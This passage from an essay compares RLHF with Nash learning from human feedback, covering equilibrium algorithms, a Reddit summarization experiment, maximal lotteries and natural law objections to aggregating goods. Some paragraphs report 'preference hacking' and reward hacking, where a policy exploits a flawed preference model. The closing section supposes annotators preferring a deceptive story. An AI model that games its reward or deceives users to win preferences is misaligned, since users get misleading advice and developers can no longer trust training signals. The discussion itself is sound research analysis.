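Blending in the reference policy stabilizes the process because the opponent then moves less than the current policy does. With a step size of 2/(τ(t+2)) in round t, counting from zero, the first opponent is the reference policy. In the free-evening example with τ = 0.1, the first round moves the advice from equal shares to 42% language, 25% visit and 33% choir. Later rounds approach the equilibrium of 40%, 31% and 28%.

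Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the distance from the equilibrium satisfies

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1))

Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound, but weakening the penalty raises it steeply. At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds. At τ = 0.008, the penalty strength used in the experiments, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 12.5, which guarantees very little, though the algorithm may do better than this worst case.

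The proof applies to a policy that stores a separate probability for every response, which a language model cannot do. Munos and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which the model writes one response and a blend of the model and the reference policy writes another, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The preference model then compares the two. If it gives the first response a better than even chance of being preferred, training makes that response more likely, subject to the penalty. They leave to future work the question of how far the token-by-token blend departs from the one in the theorem. They also describe a version that asks people directly during training instead of using a preference model.

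### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned a language model on example summaries and used the result as the reference policy. From that same model, they trained one RLHF model and several equilibrium-seeking models for 10,000 steps each. The equilibrium-seeking models differed in β, the weight of the reference policy in the blended opponent.

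The researchers used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google language model, in place of human judges, who would have been ideal. It compared each pair of models on 2,000 samples, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent (β) | Win rate against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
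| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy alone) | 14.8% |

The best variant won 59.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF model and beat every other model in the experiment. But the advantage depends heavily on β, and choosing the best of eight settings after seeing the results biases the comparison in the method's favor. Pure self-play performed about as well as RLHF. The RLHF model was a strong baseline, winning 99% of its comparisons with the starting model.

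Munos and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate that the approach works on language models, "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". The two methods are hard to compare fairly because they rely on different learned models. The preference model agreed with annotators on about 78% of test comparisons at its best, and the reward model on about 76%, so some of the difference in results may come from a slightly better learned model. The researchers also did little tuning. A pairwise judge may favour NLHF too, since it measures the kind of quantity NLHF trains on.

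The model with β at 1 was trained only to beat the starting model, yet PaLM 2 preferred it to the starting model 94.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the self-play model. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy learns to exploit the preference model's errors. Training without a reward model therefore still risks exploiting a flawed measure of what people want.

### Maximal lotteries

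The NLHF equilibrium had already appeared in voting theory as the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras studied in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities such that no other lottery beats it on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that NLHF without the penalty produces a maximal lottery.

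The proof compares two ways of counting the same votes. Voting theorists use the margin, which is the number of people who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. NLHF uses the share who prefer A. If a share p prefers A and everyone else prefers B, the margin divided by the number of voters is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Doubling every share and subtracting 1 doesn't change which lottery has the best worst case, so the two problems have the same solution.

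The theorem assumes that a person with no preference counts as half a vote for each side, but comparison data usually record only which response someone selected. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the result still holds if people with no preference choose at random. It could fail if they tended to pick the first response shown, so the researchers recommend randomizing the order. The theorem also omits the penalty, so a model trained with one only approximates a maximal lottery. In the three-type example, the penalty shifted the shares from 38%, 38% and 23% to 40%, 31% and 28%.

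Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote.

Reward maximization nevertheless chooses red. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier shown that Bradley–Terry scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Red gets seven points, blue six and green two. Red wins because all five voters rank it above green, while two of them rank blue last.

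The maximal lottery chooses blue with certainty, so an equilibrium method does not always produce a mixture. If 60% of annotators ranked the advice to join the choir first, the unpenalized equilibrium would recommend only that, however highly the other 40% thought of the visit. The three-type example produced a mixture because no option beat both of the others.

The example also shows that an option with no chance of winning can affect the result. Without green, red gets two points and blue gets three, so reward maximization chooses blue. Adding green, which no voter ranks first, changes the choice to red. The maximal lottery chooses blue in both cases.

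Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed these predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 synthetic comparisons from the imaginary voters. For the equilibrium method, they used Swamy and colleagues' self-play preference optimization (SPO).

| Voters' preferences | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Red, with probability near 1 | Blue, with probability near 1 |
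| Five voters, red and blue only | Blue, with probability near 1 | Blue, with probability near 1 |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Green, with probability 1 | About 33% each |

In the last case, nothing in the votes favours green, and RLHF settled on it arbitrarily. The SPO result for the cycle is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers gave SPO an extra incentive to vary its answers and made 10% of each training batch an even sample of the three colours. Both measures push towards equal shares, which was also the predicted result. These measures cannot explain the first two results, where SPO settled almost entirely on blue. The experiments are very simple, with one-word answers and a preference function that looked up the voters' percentages directly, so they test the theory more than performance on realistic requests.

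Maura-Rivero and colleagues also question the data. They ask what it means for a person to prefer one response to another, and whether showing people pairs of sentences is a realistic way to learn which they prefer.

### Self-play variants and recent results

SPO turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The current policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a reward equal to its average probability of beating the others. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the responses with high rewards more likely. SPO recalculates the rewards at each step because the competing responses change with the policy. In the free-evening example, advice to study the language would get a high reward while the model mostly recommended the choir, and a lower one once it mostly recommended the visit.

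Another variant comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons against a fixed opponent. In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues developed an online version that generates new pairs of responses from the current policy during training. Munos and colleagues describe online IPO as an approximation to the Nash equilibrium that corresponds to pure self-play. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that it did better than RLHF on the same summarization dataset, again with a PaLM 2 judge. Its relative performance was different in the Nash-MD experiments, perhaps because Calandriello and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately.

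The Nash-MD and maximal lottery papers both report research experiments, not the training of a released assistant, though several of their authors worked at Google DeepMind.

More recent work has tried to make training more stable and to change what the players optimize. One approach, extragradient, takes a trial step, calculates the direction of improvement from there, and uses that direction for the real step. This counteracts the tendency to circle the equilibrium.

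Horwitz and colleagues keep the game but object to its reliance on averages. Advice to join a choir might delight half the annotators and seem useless to the others, yet have the same win rate as bland advice that everyone finds acceptable. A policy can also have a good average while failing badly on a few prompts. The researchers replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. One of these, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases, such as the worst quarter.

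They tested this change on requests that raise safety concerns. A response won only if a language model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. On randomly chosen prompts, their best-performing model beat the starting model 82.2% of the time. It also scored one to three percentage points higher on safety than the same method without the risk adjustment, and the judge preferred it at least as often.

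The differences were larger on the hardest prompts. Horwitz and colleagues took the 12.5% of prompts on which each model did worst and measured its win rate against eight opponents:

| Model | Random prompts | Prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Nash-MD | 22.9% | 28.0% |
| IPO in self-play | 27.1% | 33.8% |
| Extragradient | 27.9% | 32.4% |
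| IPO with the best risk adjustment | 37.1% | 40.3% |

All three ordinary equilibrium methods improved greatly on the starting model, but on their worst prompts they still won only about a quarter to a third of comparisons. The gain from the risk adjustment is less certain. The evaluation used 100 samples, and on random prompts the reported spreads for the two IPO models were 12.3 and 9.5 percentage points, about as large as the gap between the models. The equilibrium methods were compared only with one another and with the starting model, so these results do not show how any of them would perform against a model trained with RLHF.

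## The case that equilibrium-seeking escapes the objection

Grisez's dilemma applies to anyone who claims that one option contains more good than its rivals. There are four arguments that NLHF makes no such claim, concerning win rates, preference cycles, small improvements and how people choose among acceptable options. Neither the machine learning researchers nor the natural law theorists make this case, so applying each argument to NLHF is an inference.

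### Win rates and amounts of good

In RLHF, if the advice to visit the neighbour scores 1.5, that score doesn't depend on what else the model might have said. A win rate is defined only against a particular opponent. In the three-type example, a policy that always recommends the language wins 69.2% of comparisons with one that always recommends the choir, but only 38.3% with one that always recommends the visit, and neither figure measures how good the language advice is.

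The value of the game, meaning the win rate that the best policy can guarantee, is one half for every possible set of preferences, whether annotators think all three pieces of advice are excellent or dreadful. If a developer adds a fourth piece of advice that everyone prefers to the other three, the equilibrium policy switches entirely to it. The value of the game stays at one half, although it would have risen if it measured an amount of good. A developer who has found the equilibrium can therefore claim that no rival policy beats it on average, but not that the value of the game is a total of friendship, knowledge and beauty.

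By itself this is a fairly weak argument, because the level of a reward score is arbitrary too. The better contrast is that gaps between reward scores add up, as expected on a scale with a unit, while the probabilities in a preference model don't have to follow any such rule.

NLHF still averages over people, prompts and responses, but it averages how often people prefer one response to another, and counting preferences is different from adding up goods. New natural law theorists accept this kind of counting in at least one setting. In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, Finnis (1990) discusses hard cases, where several rulings are consistent with the law and no scale can rank them. Telling judges to "balance" the considerations can then only mean telling them to keep all of them in mind and choose or, in the highest court, to hear the arguments and vote. A five-to-four vote settles the case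 without showing that the winning side offered more good.

The comparison with a court has limits. Judges hear arguments before they vote, and the community has given them authority to decide. Annotators may have heard no arguments, and they have no authority over how the user spends her evening.

### Cycles

Finnis describes aggregative reasoning as ranking all the options on a single scale, in a transitive order, which rules out cycles. Reward models always produce such an order. A preference model can represent a cyclic preference among the visit, the language and the choir, and the equilibrium policy then recommends each of them some of the time. This does not fit Finnis's description of aggregative reasoning.

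He qualifies the description in a footnote, where he says that a single option that "dominates" the rest is enough to remove any morally significant choice, even if nobody can rank the others. The argument from cycles therefore does not help NLHF when one option beats all the others, because the unpenalized equilibrium then selects only that option, as a score maximizer might.

Finnis also remarks that game theory and decision theory admittedly cannot handle intransitivity. His example is a judge who finds that rulings rank differently by fit with existing law than by moral soundness. He compares the search for a single right answer to looking for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic. The remark is too strong for game theory. Von Neumann's theorem covers games in which every move loses to some other move, such as rock, paper, scissors. Game theory cannot identify a best move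 in such a game, but Finnis would probably not object to that, since he thinks hard cases have no best answer.

A theorem from voting theory strengthens the argument. Koons considers and rejects a defence of incomparability based on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The defence treats each basic good as a voter who votes for whichever option offers more of it. Arrow proved that no rule can turn such votes into a ranking of the options while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single voter dictates the result and that the order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that the key conditions can be met if the rule may return a lottery instead of a ranking, and that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that meets them.

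Koons has two replies to the Arrow argument. The first is that one could reject some of the theorem's conditions, for example by letting the size of an advantage count. The second is that the theorem shows at most that some options have no ranking, whereas the new natural law theorists need incomparability nearly everywhere. Applying the theorem to NLHF is also difficult because the voters are annotators, so the theorem's relevance to basic goods depends on how well their votes reflect those goods.

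### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a standard test for whether two options are equal in value, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that also seems wrong. In general, if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equal.

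The earlier example of a language class with a better teacher applied this test to RLHF. To compare the two methods, let A be advice to take a language course, A+ advice to take the same course with free books, and B advice to visit the neighbour. Suppose annotators prefer A+ to A in 90% of comparisons, but split evenly between B and A, and also between B and A+.

| Comparison | Annotators | Bradley–Terry prediction |
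|---|---|---|
| Course with books over plain course | 90% | 76% |
| Course with books over visit | 50% | 64% |
| Visit over plain course | 50% | 64% |

If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of about 0.58 for the course with books, 0 for the visit and −0.58 for the plain course. These scores misstate all three comparisons. For example, annotators split evenly between the course with books and the visit, but the scores imply that they prefer the course with books 64% to 36%. Unpenalized reward maximization then recommends the course with books every time, so the free books determine the choice between knowledge and friendship.

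The equilibrium is different. Consider any policy that recommends the plain course with probability q. Against a rival that always recommends the course with books, its win rate is

0.5 − 0.4q

An equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every rival, so q must be zero. Any mixture of the course with books (A+) and the visit (B) meets this requirement, including a policy that recommends only one of them. It wins exactly half the time against a rival that always recommends A+ or always recommends B, and at least half the time against one that always recommends the plain course. These mixtures are therefore the only equilibria, so the method rules out the plain course and leaves A+ and B unranked.

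New natural law theorists would say much the same about the options themselves. George (1992) distinguishes basic values from purely instrumental ones such as money, and applies the incommensurability thesis only to the basic ones. Free books are a means to learning and save the user money, so they make the course better as a course without making it better than friendship. Finnis says that we should look for good answers to hard questions and reject bad ones, but "should not dream of finding a best answer".

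The result also matches a standard of rational choice that the economist Amartya Sen distinguished from choosing the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this standard requires only that a person choose an option that is not worse than any other. Confusingly, Sen called this "maximization" and used "optimization" for seeking an option at least as good as all the others. Grisez's dilemma concerns an option with more good than its rivals, so it has much less force against Sen's weaker standard, which both A+ and B satisfy.

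The test also helps NLHF because its three comparisons together can distinguish a tie from an incomparable pair, which a single even split cannot do. If the plain course and the visit were equal in value, and annotators' choices tracked value, adding the free books would have shifted the second comparison in the course's favor.

Ruling out equality doesn't establish incomparability. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation in which they are comparable but neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal. Boot answers that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability instead. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better", which may have borderline cases as "bald" does. Others think that one option is better but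 we don't know enough to tell which. The comparisons in the table fit all of these explanations, and the equilibria would be the same under each. NLHF passes the test because it leaves the options unranked, which it does only while both splits are exactly even.

NLHF implies an answer to a disputed question about incomparable options and chance. Caspar Hare imagines two gambles on the same coin. The first gives an improved A on heads and an improved B on tails, and the second gives plain B on heads and plain A on tails. The first gamble seems better because it is sure to bring an improvement, yet however the coin falls, its outcome is no better than the other gamble's. Hare favours the first gamble, but philosophers disagree about the case. Now treat the gambles as policies, and suppose that each improved option beats its plain version 90% of the time and that every comparison between an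 A and a B is even. If the policies share a coin, as in Hare's case, each wins half the time. NLHF instead draws the two responses independently, so an improved option sometimes meets its own plain version, and the first policy wins 70% of the time. NLHF therefore favours the first policy, in line with Hare.

### What settles the choice when nothing ranks the options

With a mixture of A+ and B, something still has to determine how often the model recommends each. In training, the penalty for leaving the reference policy does this. Suppose the starting model recommends the course with books 20% of the time, the plain course 20% and the visit 60%. Applying the fixed-point equation to each method's own quantities gives these shares, in the order course with books, plain course, visit:

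| Penalty strength τ | Equilibrium | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22%, 18%, 60% | 33%, 11%, 56% |
| 0.1 | 28%, 7%, 65% | 99%, 0%, 1% |
| 0.01 | 25%, 0%, 75% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

As the penalty shrinks, reward maximization gives everything to the course with books. The equilibrium approaches one recommendation of that course for every three of the visit, which is their ratio in the starting model. The reason is visible in the equation for the ratio. Write p for the share of the course with books, q for the share of the plain course and μ for the reference policy:

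p / π(visit) = [μ(course with books) / μ(visit)] × exp(0.4q/τ)

The course with books gains on the visit only by beating the plain course, so its advantage depends on how often the plain course appears. As τ goes to zero, the plain course's share, q, falls roughly as exp(−0.4p/τ). Because p never falls below its reference share of 20%, q falls much faster than τ. So q/τ goes to zero, the last factor goes to 1, and only the reference ratio remains.

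For new natural law theorists, too, something other than a ranking settles the choice among acceptable options. Finnis writes that in a free choice "nothing but the choosing itself settles which option is chosen". In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez describes a procedure he calls discernment. A person first gathers the facts, applies moral norms and examines her motives. If two good options are left, she compares her feelings about each with the feelings that go with her faith and chooses the option that fits better. Grisez says that she is perceiving an inward harmony, not measuring anything. In one of his examples, a father deciding whether to take his family to the back country or the beach should consult the feelings he has when he is at his best as a husband and father.

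At very small penalties, NLHF follows a roughly similar order. The comparisons eliminate the inferior option, the plain course, and a prior tendency divides the recommendations between the other two. With a larger penalty, the comparisons and the prior tendency act together, and at τ = 0.1 the model still recommends the plain course 7% of the time. Grisez insists on the order, and warns in *Living a Christian Life* that selecting options by feeling before they have passed every rational test amounts to abandoning reason. Occasionally recommending the plain course is harmless, but the warning would matter more if the inferior option were a lie.

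The resemblance is weaker because the father consults his own examined feelings about his family, while the reference policy reflects the text and example answers that engineers used to train the starting model. If the policy recommends the visit three times as often as the course with books, that ratio does not come from the user's feelings.

Commitment is a closer parallel if developers choose the ratio deliberately. In Finnis's example of a speed limit, people cannot show by reasoning that the benefits of driving faster than ten miles an hour outweigh the deaths and injuries, so the community decides on a limit, and courts then have a definite standard for judging drivers. A developer could likewise decide openly that a model should mention friendship and study equally often. But a community's decision binds its members because they share its benefits and burdens under a common authority,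 and a company's training choice does not bind users in this way.

Koons doubts that feelings or commitments can settle a choice between incomparable options, even for people. He argues that a feeling may be evidence that something is good for someone, but otherwise it only adds another incomparable consideration. The option that attracts a person now may differ from the one she would enjoy most or regret least. He objects similarly to commitments, because the new natural law theorists allow a person to revise them by a later choice. If he is right, NLHF's resemblance to the human procedure gives it little support, because that procedure is defective too.

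### Lotteries and choices made for a reason

A sampled response is the result of a lottery, and one could object that a lottery is not a choice made for a reason. The user decides to visit the neighbour for the sake of friendship, but a random draw determines whether the model recommends the visit or gives the other acceptable answer.

Part of the objection can be answered. The user still has to decide whether to follow the advice, and if she makes the visit, friendship is her reason. The draw explains only why she heard about the visit instead of the course. On Finnis's account, the balance of goods could not have explained that. He denies that a choice between two rationally appealing options is irrational merely because reason did not determine it.

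The natural law tradition has also accepted drawing lots for some purposes. Aquinas says that people customarily divide common property by lot when they cannot agree on how to divide it, and that they need no lots if they can agree. Grisez goes further and allows a person to flip a coin or ask the next person she meets if discernment fails in a less important matter, partly for the theological reason that he thinks the outcome then also indicates God's will. In more important matters, he recommends further inquiry, reflection and discussion if the decision can wait. A coin flip is probably suitable for deciding how to spend a free evening, but it is not suitable for deciding whether to marry or enter a religious order. A model that answers both kinds of question by sampling does not account for this difference.

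In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone (2010) examines political theorist Jon Elster's three arguments for deciding by lot: that reason does not settle the matter, that a lottery is fair, and that it improves incentives. Stone finds that all three depend on what he calls a sanitizing effect, meaning that a lottery keeps bad reasons from influencing a decision. It may also keep out good reasons, according to a review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Stone therefore recommends a lottery when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

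By this standard, the lottery in NLHF is poor. An even draw between the course and the visit would exclude every reason for favouring either, but NLHF weights the draw by the reference policy, so whatever shaped that policy also affects the draw. If the starting model learned from many advertisements for language courses, those advertisements could influence the odds. Developers could correct this by giving acceptable options equal chances in the reference policy, though they would first have to identify those options.

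A lottery also differs from a choice in what happens afterwards. Finnis says that choices last in the character of the person who makes them. Suppose the user asks the same question every week and follows the advice. With the shares in the last row of the table, she would attend the language course about one week in four and learn very little. The Stanford entry describes a related reply to the worry that someone might keep switching between incomparable careers. A career needs continued engagement to succeed, so the reasons for pursuing it count against constant switching. The model could take this into account if the user told it what she had already started. Better still, it could describe both options, explain that neither is simply better, and leave the choice to her. That answer is also a possible response, so if annotators preferred it to every response that recommends one option,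 the unpenalized equilibrium would consist of answers of that kind.

### How the case fares against the four claims

NLHF does best on the measurement claim because it counts preferences and does not need a common unit for knowledge and friendship. It does average win rates, but each win rate is just the share of comparisons won. A new natural law theorist could accept the result as a count of preferences while denying that it shows which advice is best.

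Equilibrium-seeking satisfies the comparison claim, with a qualification. In the small-improvement example, the equilibrium excludes the inferior course and leaves the visit and the course with books unranked, as the claim requires. The preference model also distinguishes unranked options from equal ones, but only through the pattern of several comparisons.

None of the four arguments helps with the reasons claim. The preference model, like a reward model, learns which response an annotator preferred but not why. The reference policy also influences the result without providing a reason for it. New natural law theorists can accept such an influence on a choice between two options that have already passed every rational test, but NLHF has no separate stage for applying those tests.

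This gap matters most for the norms claim. When a critic asked whether incommensurability would make it arbitrary to save a small child's life instead of playing another hour of golf, George answered that the thesis is consistent with there being a right answer. Finnis derives absolute norms from incommensurability. He argues that a basic good always gives a reason not to damage it, and since no other good can outweigh that reason, nobody ever has a sufficient reason to damage it intentionally. In NLHF, the failure to rank two options has the opposite effect. If annotators split evenly between the honest advice to take the course with books and the false story that the neighbour had asked after the user, the lie would remain among the acceptable responses. Developers would have to remove it beforehand, as they would in RLHF.

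## The case that it still optimizes a single criterion

Majority preferences in the three-type example form a cycle, so they cannot rank the three pieces of advice. But NLHF chooses between policies, and it can rank all of them. A critic can therefore argue that NLHF still maximizes and has only changed the quantity it maximizes. Applying the natural law criticisms to NLHF is again an inference.

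### One number for every policy

NLHF's objective gives each policy π a single real number, the lowest win rate to which any rival can hold it:

v(π) = the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π beats π′)

The equilibrium policy is the one with the highest v. Of any two policies, either one has the higher number or they tie, as these figures for the three-type example illustrate:

| Policy | Worst-case win rate | Rival that causes it |
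|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 50.0% | Any |
| Equal shares of all three | 47.5% | Always language |
| Always language | 38.3% | Always visit |
| Always visit | 30.8% | Always choir |
| Always choir | 30.8% | Always language |

The middle column ranks the policies in a single transitive order, as Finnis says aggregative reasoning does. The argument from cycles therefore applies to the preference model, which can represent a cycle among responses, but not to the objective, which ranks the policies without one.

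In NLHF, every policy except the best has a win rate below one half against its strongest opponent. The shortfall differs between policies, and training aims to remove it. A defender of NLHF could repeat that the value of the game is always one half, whatever people prefer, so it cannot be an amount of good, but only the best policy is guaranteed that value.

The same number fits the small-improvement example poorly. In that example, annotators preferred the course with free books to the plain course 90% of the time and split evenly on every comparison with the visit. Always recommending the visit or always recommending the course with books has a worst case of 50%, while always recommending the plain course has a worst case of 10%. The visit therefore ranks far above the plain course, although annotators split evenly between them. The plain course gets its low number by losing to a better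 version of itself, and new natural law theorists would drop it too. The tie between the visit and the course with books is a stronger objection, because the criterion treats two policies with the same number as equal and has no number that means "incomparable".

The training procedure also uses a single quantity. Munos and colleagues write that the preference model's output "serves as a reward". In each step the model writes a response y and its opponent writes y′. The update then moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes y more likely, multiplied by

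P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ × log(π(y)/μ(y))

Suppose the model recommends the language and the opponent recommends the choir. Leaving the penalty aside, the multiplier is 0.692 − 0.5, or about 0.19, so the update makes the model more likely to recommend the language. If the opponent recommended the visit instead, the multiplier would be about −0.12, and the update would make the model less likely to recommend the language. Subtracting one half makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The corresponding update in RLHF has the same form, with a score in place of the probability.

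Munos and colleagues themselves have doubts about scalar rewards. They hope that optimizing preferences directly will help avoid reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what its designers intended. They add that in fields such as medicine a single scalar reward may be both undesirable and hard to provide. This remark comes close to the natural law objection, but it also raises a problem for their own method. Someone comparing a treatment that prolongs life with one that leaves the patient alert enough to talk to her family has to express both considerations in one choice, and the preference model turns many such choices into one probability.

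Unlike a score in RLHF, this reward changes with the opponent until training reaches the equilibrium. In the three-type example, all three responses then have a win rate of one half, so any mixture of them maximizes the reward. Only the equilibrium shares maximize the worst-case win rate. The critic should therefore name the worst-case win rate as the single criterion, since no fixed score for each response would single out those shares.

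*The Specification Trap* supports a broader version of this argument. It criticizes optimizing any fixed formal object that stands for human values, including a "learned preference representation" as well as a reward function. It accepts that a system can keep several incommensurable objectives without ranking them. But the system must eventually select one policy, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision in each case. NLHF seems to combine the first two, because it weights each side of a disagreement by the number of people on it and uses the reference policy to split its recommendations when the sides tie.

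The argument is weaker against NLHF than against RLHF, however, because a preference model does not have to rank all outcomes in a single order. The essay also limits its criticism to specifications that developers have stopped revising. That criticism would not apply to a preference model that developers kept updating, although the model would still give each policy one number.

### One family of games

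Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, describe a family of games that includes both methods. They apply a function Ψ to each preference probability before averaging, and look for the policy with the best worst case:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′))

If Ψ(t) = t, the payoff is the raw probability and the game is NLHF. If Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), the payoff is the log-odds, and ordinary reward maximization follows in three steps, provided that the Bradley–Terry formula holds:

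1. Under Bradley–Terry, P(y beats y′) divided by P(y′ beats y) equals exp(r(y) − r(y′)). Its logarithm is r(y) − r(y′), so the payoff is the difference between the two scores.
2. The average payoff is therefore the average score under π minus the average score under π′.
3. The rival controls only the second of these averages. Its best move is to choose the highest-scoring response, whatever π does, so the best π is the one with the highest average score.

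The last line is the RLHF objective without its penalty. In an earlier paper, Azar and colleagues used a similar function outside game theory. Their version also includes RLHF as a special case, and they derived IPO from it by setting Ψ(t) = t.

This derivation makes it hard to say that RLHF optimizes and NLHF does something else. Under Bradley–Terry, the two objectives differ only in what they do to each probability before averaging it. Shi and colleagues remark that the original NLHF paper did not demonstrate the advantages of using the raw probability as the payoff. Nothing about knowledge or friendship seems to favour raw probabilities over log-odds. The best argument for raw probabilities is probably that a share of people is easy to interpret, but that is an argument about counting preferences.

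The derivation assumes Bradley–Terry, which fails when preferences form a cycle. The log-odds are then no longer differences between scores, and the game no longer reduces to maximizing an average. In the three-type example, the log-odds game recommends the language and the visit 38.6% of the time each and the choir 22.7%. NLHF recommends the first two 38.3% of the time each and the choir 23.3%. Whether engineers first force the judgments into a single set of scores matters much more in this example than the choice of payoff function. Shi and colleagues present the log-odds game without the Bradley–Terry assumption as a generalization of RLHF, and find that it shares NLHF's consistency properties.

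A critic has a stronger case when Bradley–Terry holds. If one response has the highest score, it beats every other response more than half the time, so a policy that always gives it wins more than half the time against any other policy. Always giving that response is therefore the only equilibrium, and it also has the highest average score. With scores of 1.5 for the visit, 1.0 for the language and 0.5 for the choir, both methods produce a policy that always recommends the visit.

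This result holds only if the policy can use any mixture of responses and training imposes no penalty, and Munos and colleagues accept it under those conditions. In their example of a bad, a middling and a good response, the methods disagreed only because the policy had to give the bad response exactly twice as often as the good one. They also describe a softer restriction with a similar effect. The policy first decides how often to give the middling response, then divides the remaining probability between the other two, with a heavy penalty for departing from a two-to-one split. Both restrictions stop the policy from giving the good response every time.

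The usual penalty also makes the methods behave differently, but much of that difference comes from scale. With τ at 0.1 and equal reference shares, RLHF recommends the visit more than 99% of the time and NLHF about 72%. Win rates vary less than scores, so the same penalty restrains NLHF more. With its τ reduced to 0.025, NLHF also recommends the visit 99% of the time.

In such a case, RLHF and NLHF give the user the same advice, so a new natural law theorist who objects to it from RLHF also has to consider it from NLHF. A defender of NLHF can correctly reply that a vote and a measurement sometimes give the same result for different reasons, but any advantage for NLHF would then have to lie in how developers justify the advice.

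### Preferences and reasons

NLHF's payoff counts preferences, but under the reasons claim a bare preference is not a reason to act. Finnis does not state the claim in those words, but his definition of a reason implies it. He reserves the word for purposes that rest on understanding a basic good, though he says people often use it for any purpose, even one that rests only on a feeling. A preference may rest on such an understanding or only on a feeling.

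Finnis's criticism of the economic analysis of law is closer to a criticism of preference satisfaction. This school, whose best-known member is Richard Posner, tries to settle questions of social order by adding up the net good of each option. It measures that good as wealth, the money people would be willing and able to pay for the option they prefer. Finnis objects that the goods at stake have no such common factor. He also objects that the school sees no difference in principle between buying the right to injure people intentionally and buying the right to skip a precaution that would have prevented the same number of accidental injuries.

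NLHF resembles this technique, with annotators' choices in place of payments, but it is less open to criticism in some respects. Wealth maximization gives more influence to people who can pay more, whereas NLHF can count every annotator's choice equally. A payment is also supposed to measure how much someone wants a thing, while a comparison records only which of two things she chose. The objection about a common factor therefore applies less strongly to NLHF, whose common factor is presented as only a count of choices. But both methods use people's preferences as the final standard.

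Finnis (1990), in *Allocating Risks and Suffering*, grants that economic analysis helps with questions of justice by drawing attention to the side effects of what people do. He denies that a fuller account of benefits and burdens would be enough, because economics does not cover commutative justice, which concerns what individuals owe one another in their dealings. In the free-evening example, the user has an obligation of this kind if they have promised to look in on the neighbour. The annotators compare two pieces of advice on the user's behalf, and the neighbour takes no part. Her claim to the visit affects the win rate only if annotators happen to think of it.

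Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from outside the natural law tradition. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that adding up many people's preferences may not track value, welfare or what is morally acceptable. They also criticize alignment methods for treating judgments about a particular norm, such as honesty, as overall preferences. NLHF averages over annotators as RLHF does, so the criticism should apply to it too. Their alternative differs from Finnis's, though. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have negotiated, whereas Finnis would say that agreement alone does not make a standard reasonable.

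Treating preferences as evidence of reasons would be compatible with the theory, but the NLHF objective doesn't include this step. Suppose the advice to visit the neighbour wins 55% of its comparisons, and the developer discovers that it wins because it opens with a compliment. She should discount those comparisons, but the equilibrium will stay the same until she changes the data or the preference model, and the win rate gives her no reason to change either.

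Finnis's account of choice raises a further difficulty, even when annotators think carefully. He observes that after a person chooses between two reasonable options, the considerations for the chosen one usually seem to outweigh the rest, but this only reflects her own dispositions and sentiments. If 60% of careful annotators prefer the advice to visit the neighbour, that figure may reflect how they settled a question that reason left open, and it gives the user no reason to settle it the same way.

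### A wrong that most people prefer

Finnis's examples of acts excluded by the norms claim are intentional killing, intentional injury, enslavement, and deliberate deception to secure desired results. Suppose annotators cannot check the false story that the neighbour has been asking after the user, and prefer it to each honest response 60% of the time.

Consider a policy that tells the lie with probability p and otherwise gives honest advice. Its win rate against a rival that always lies is

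0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.1p

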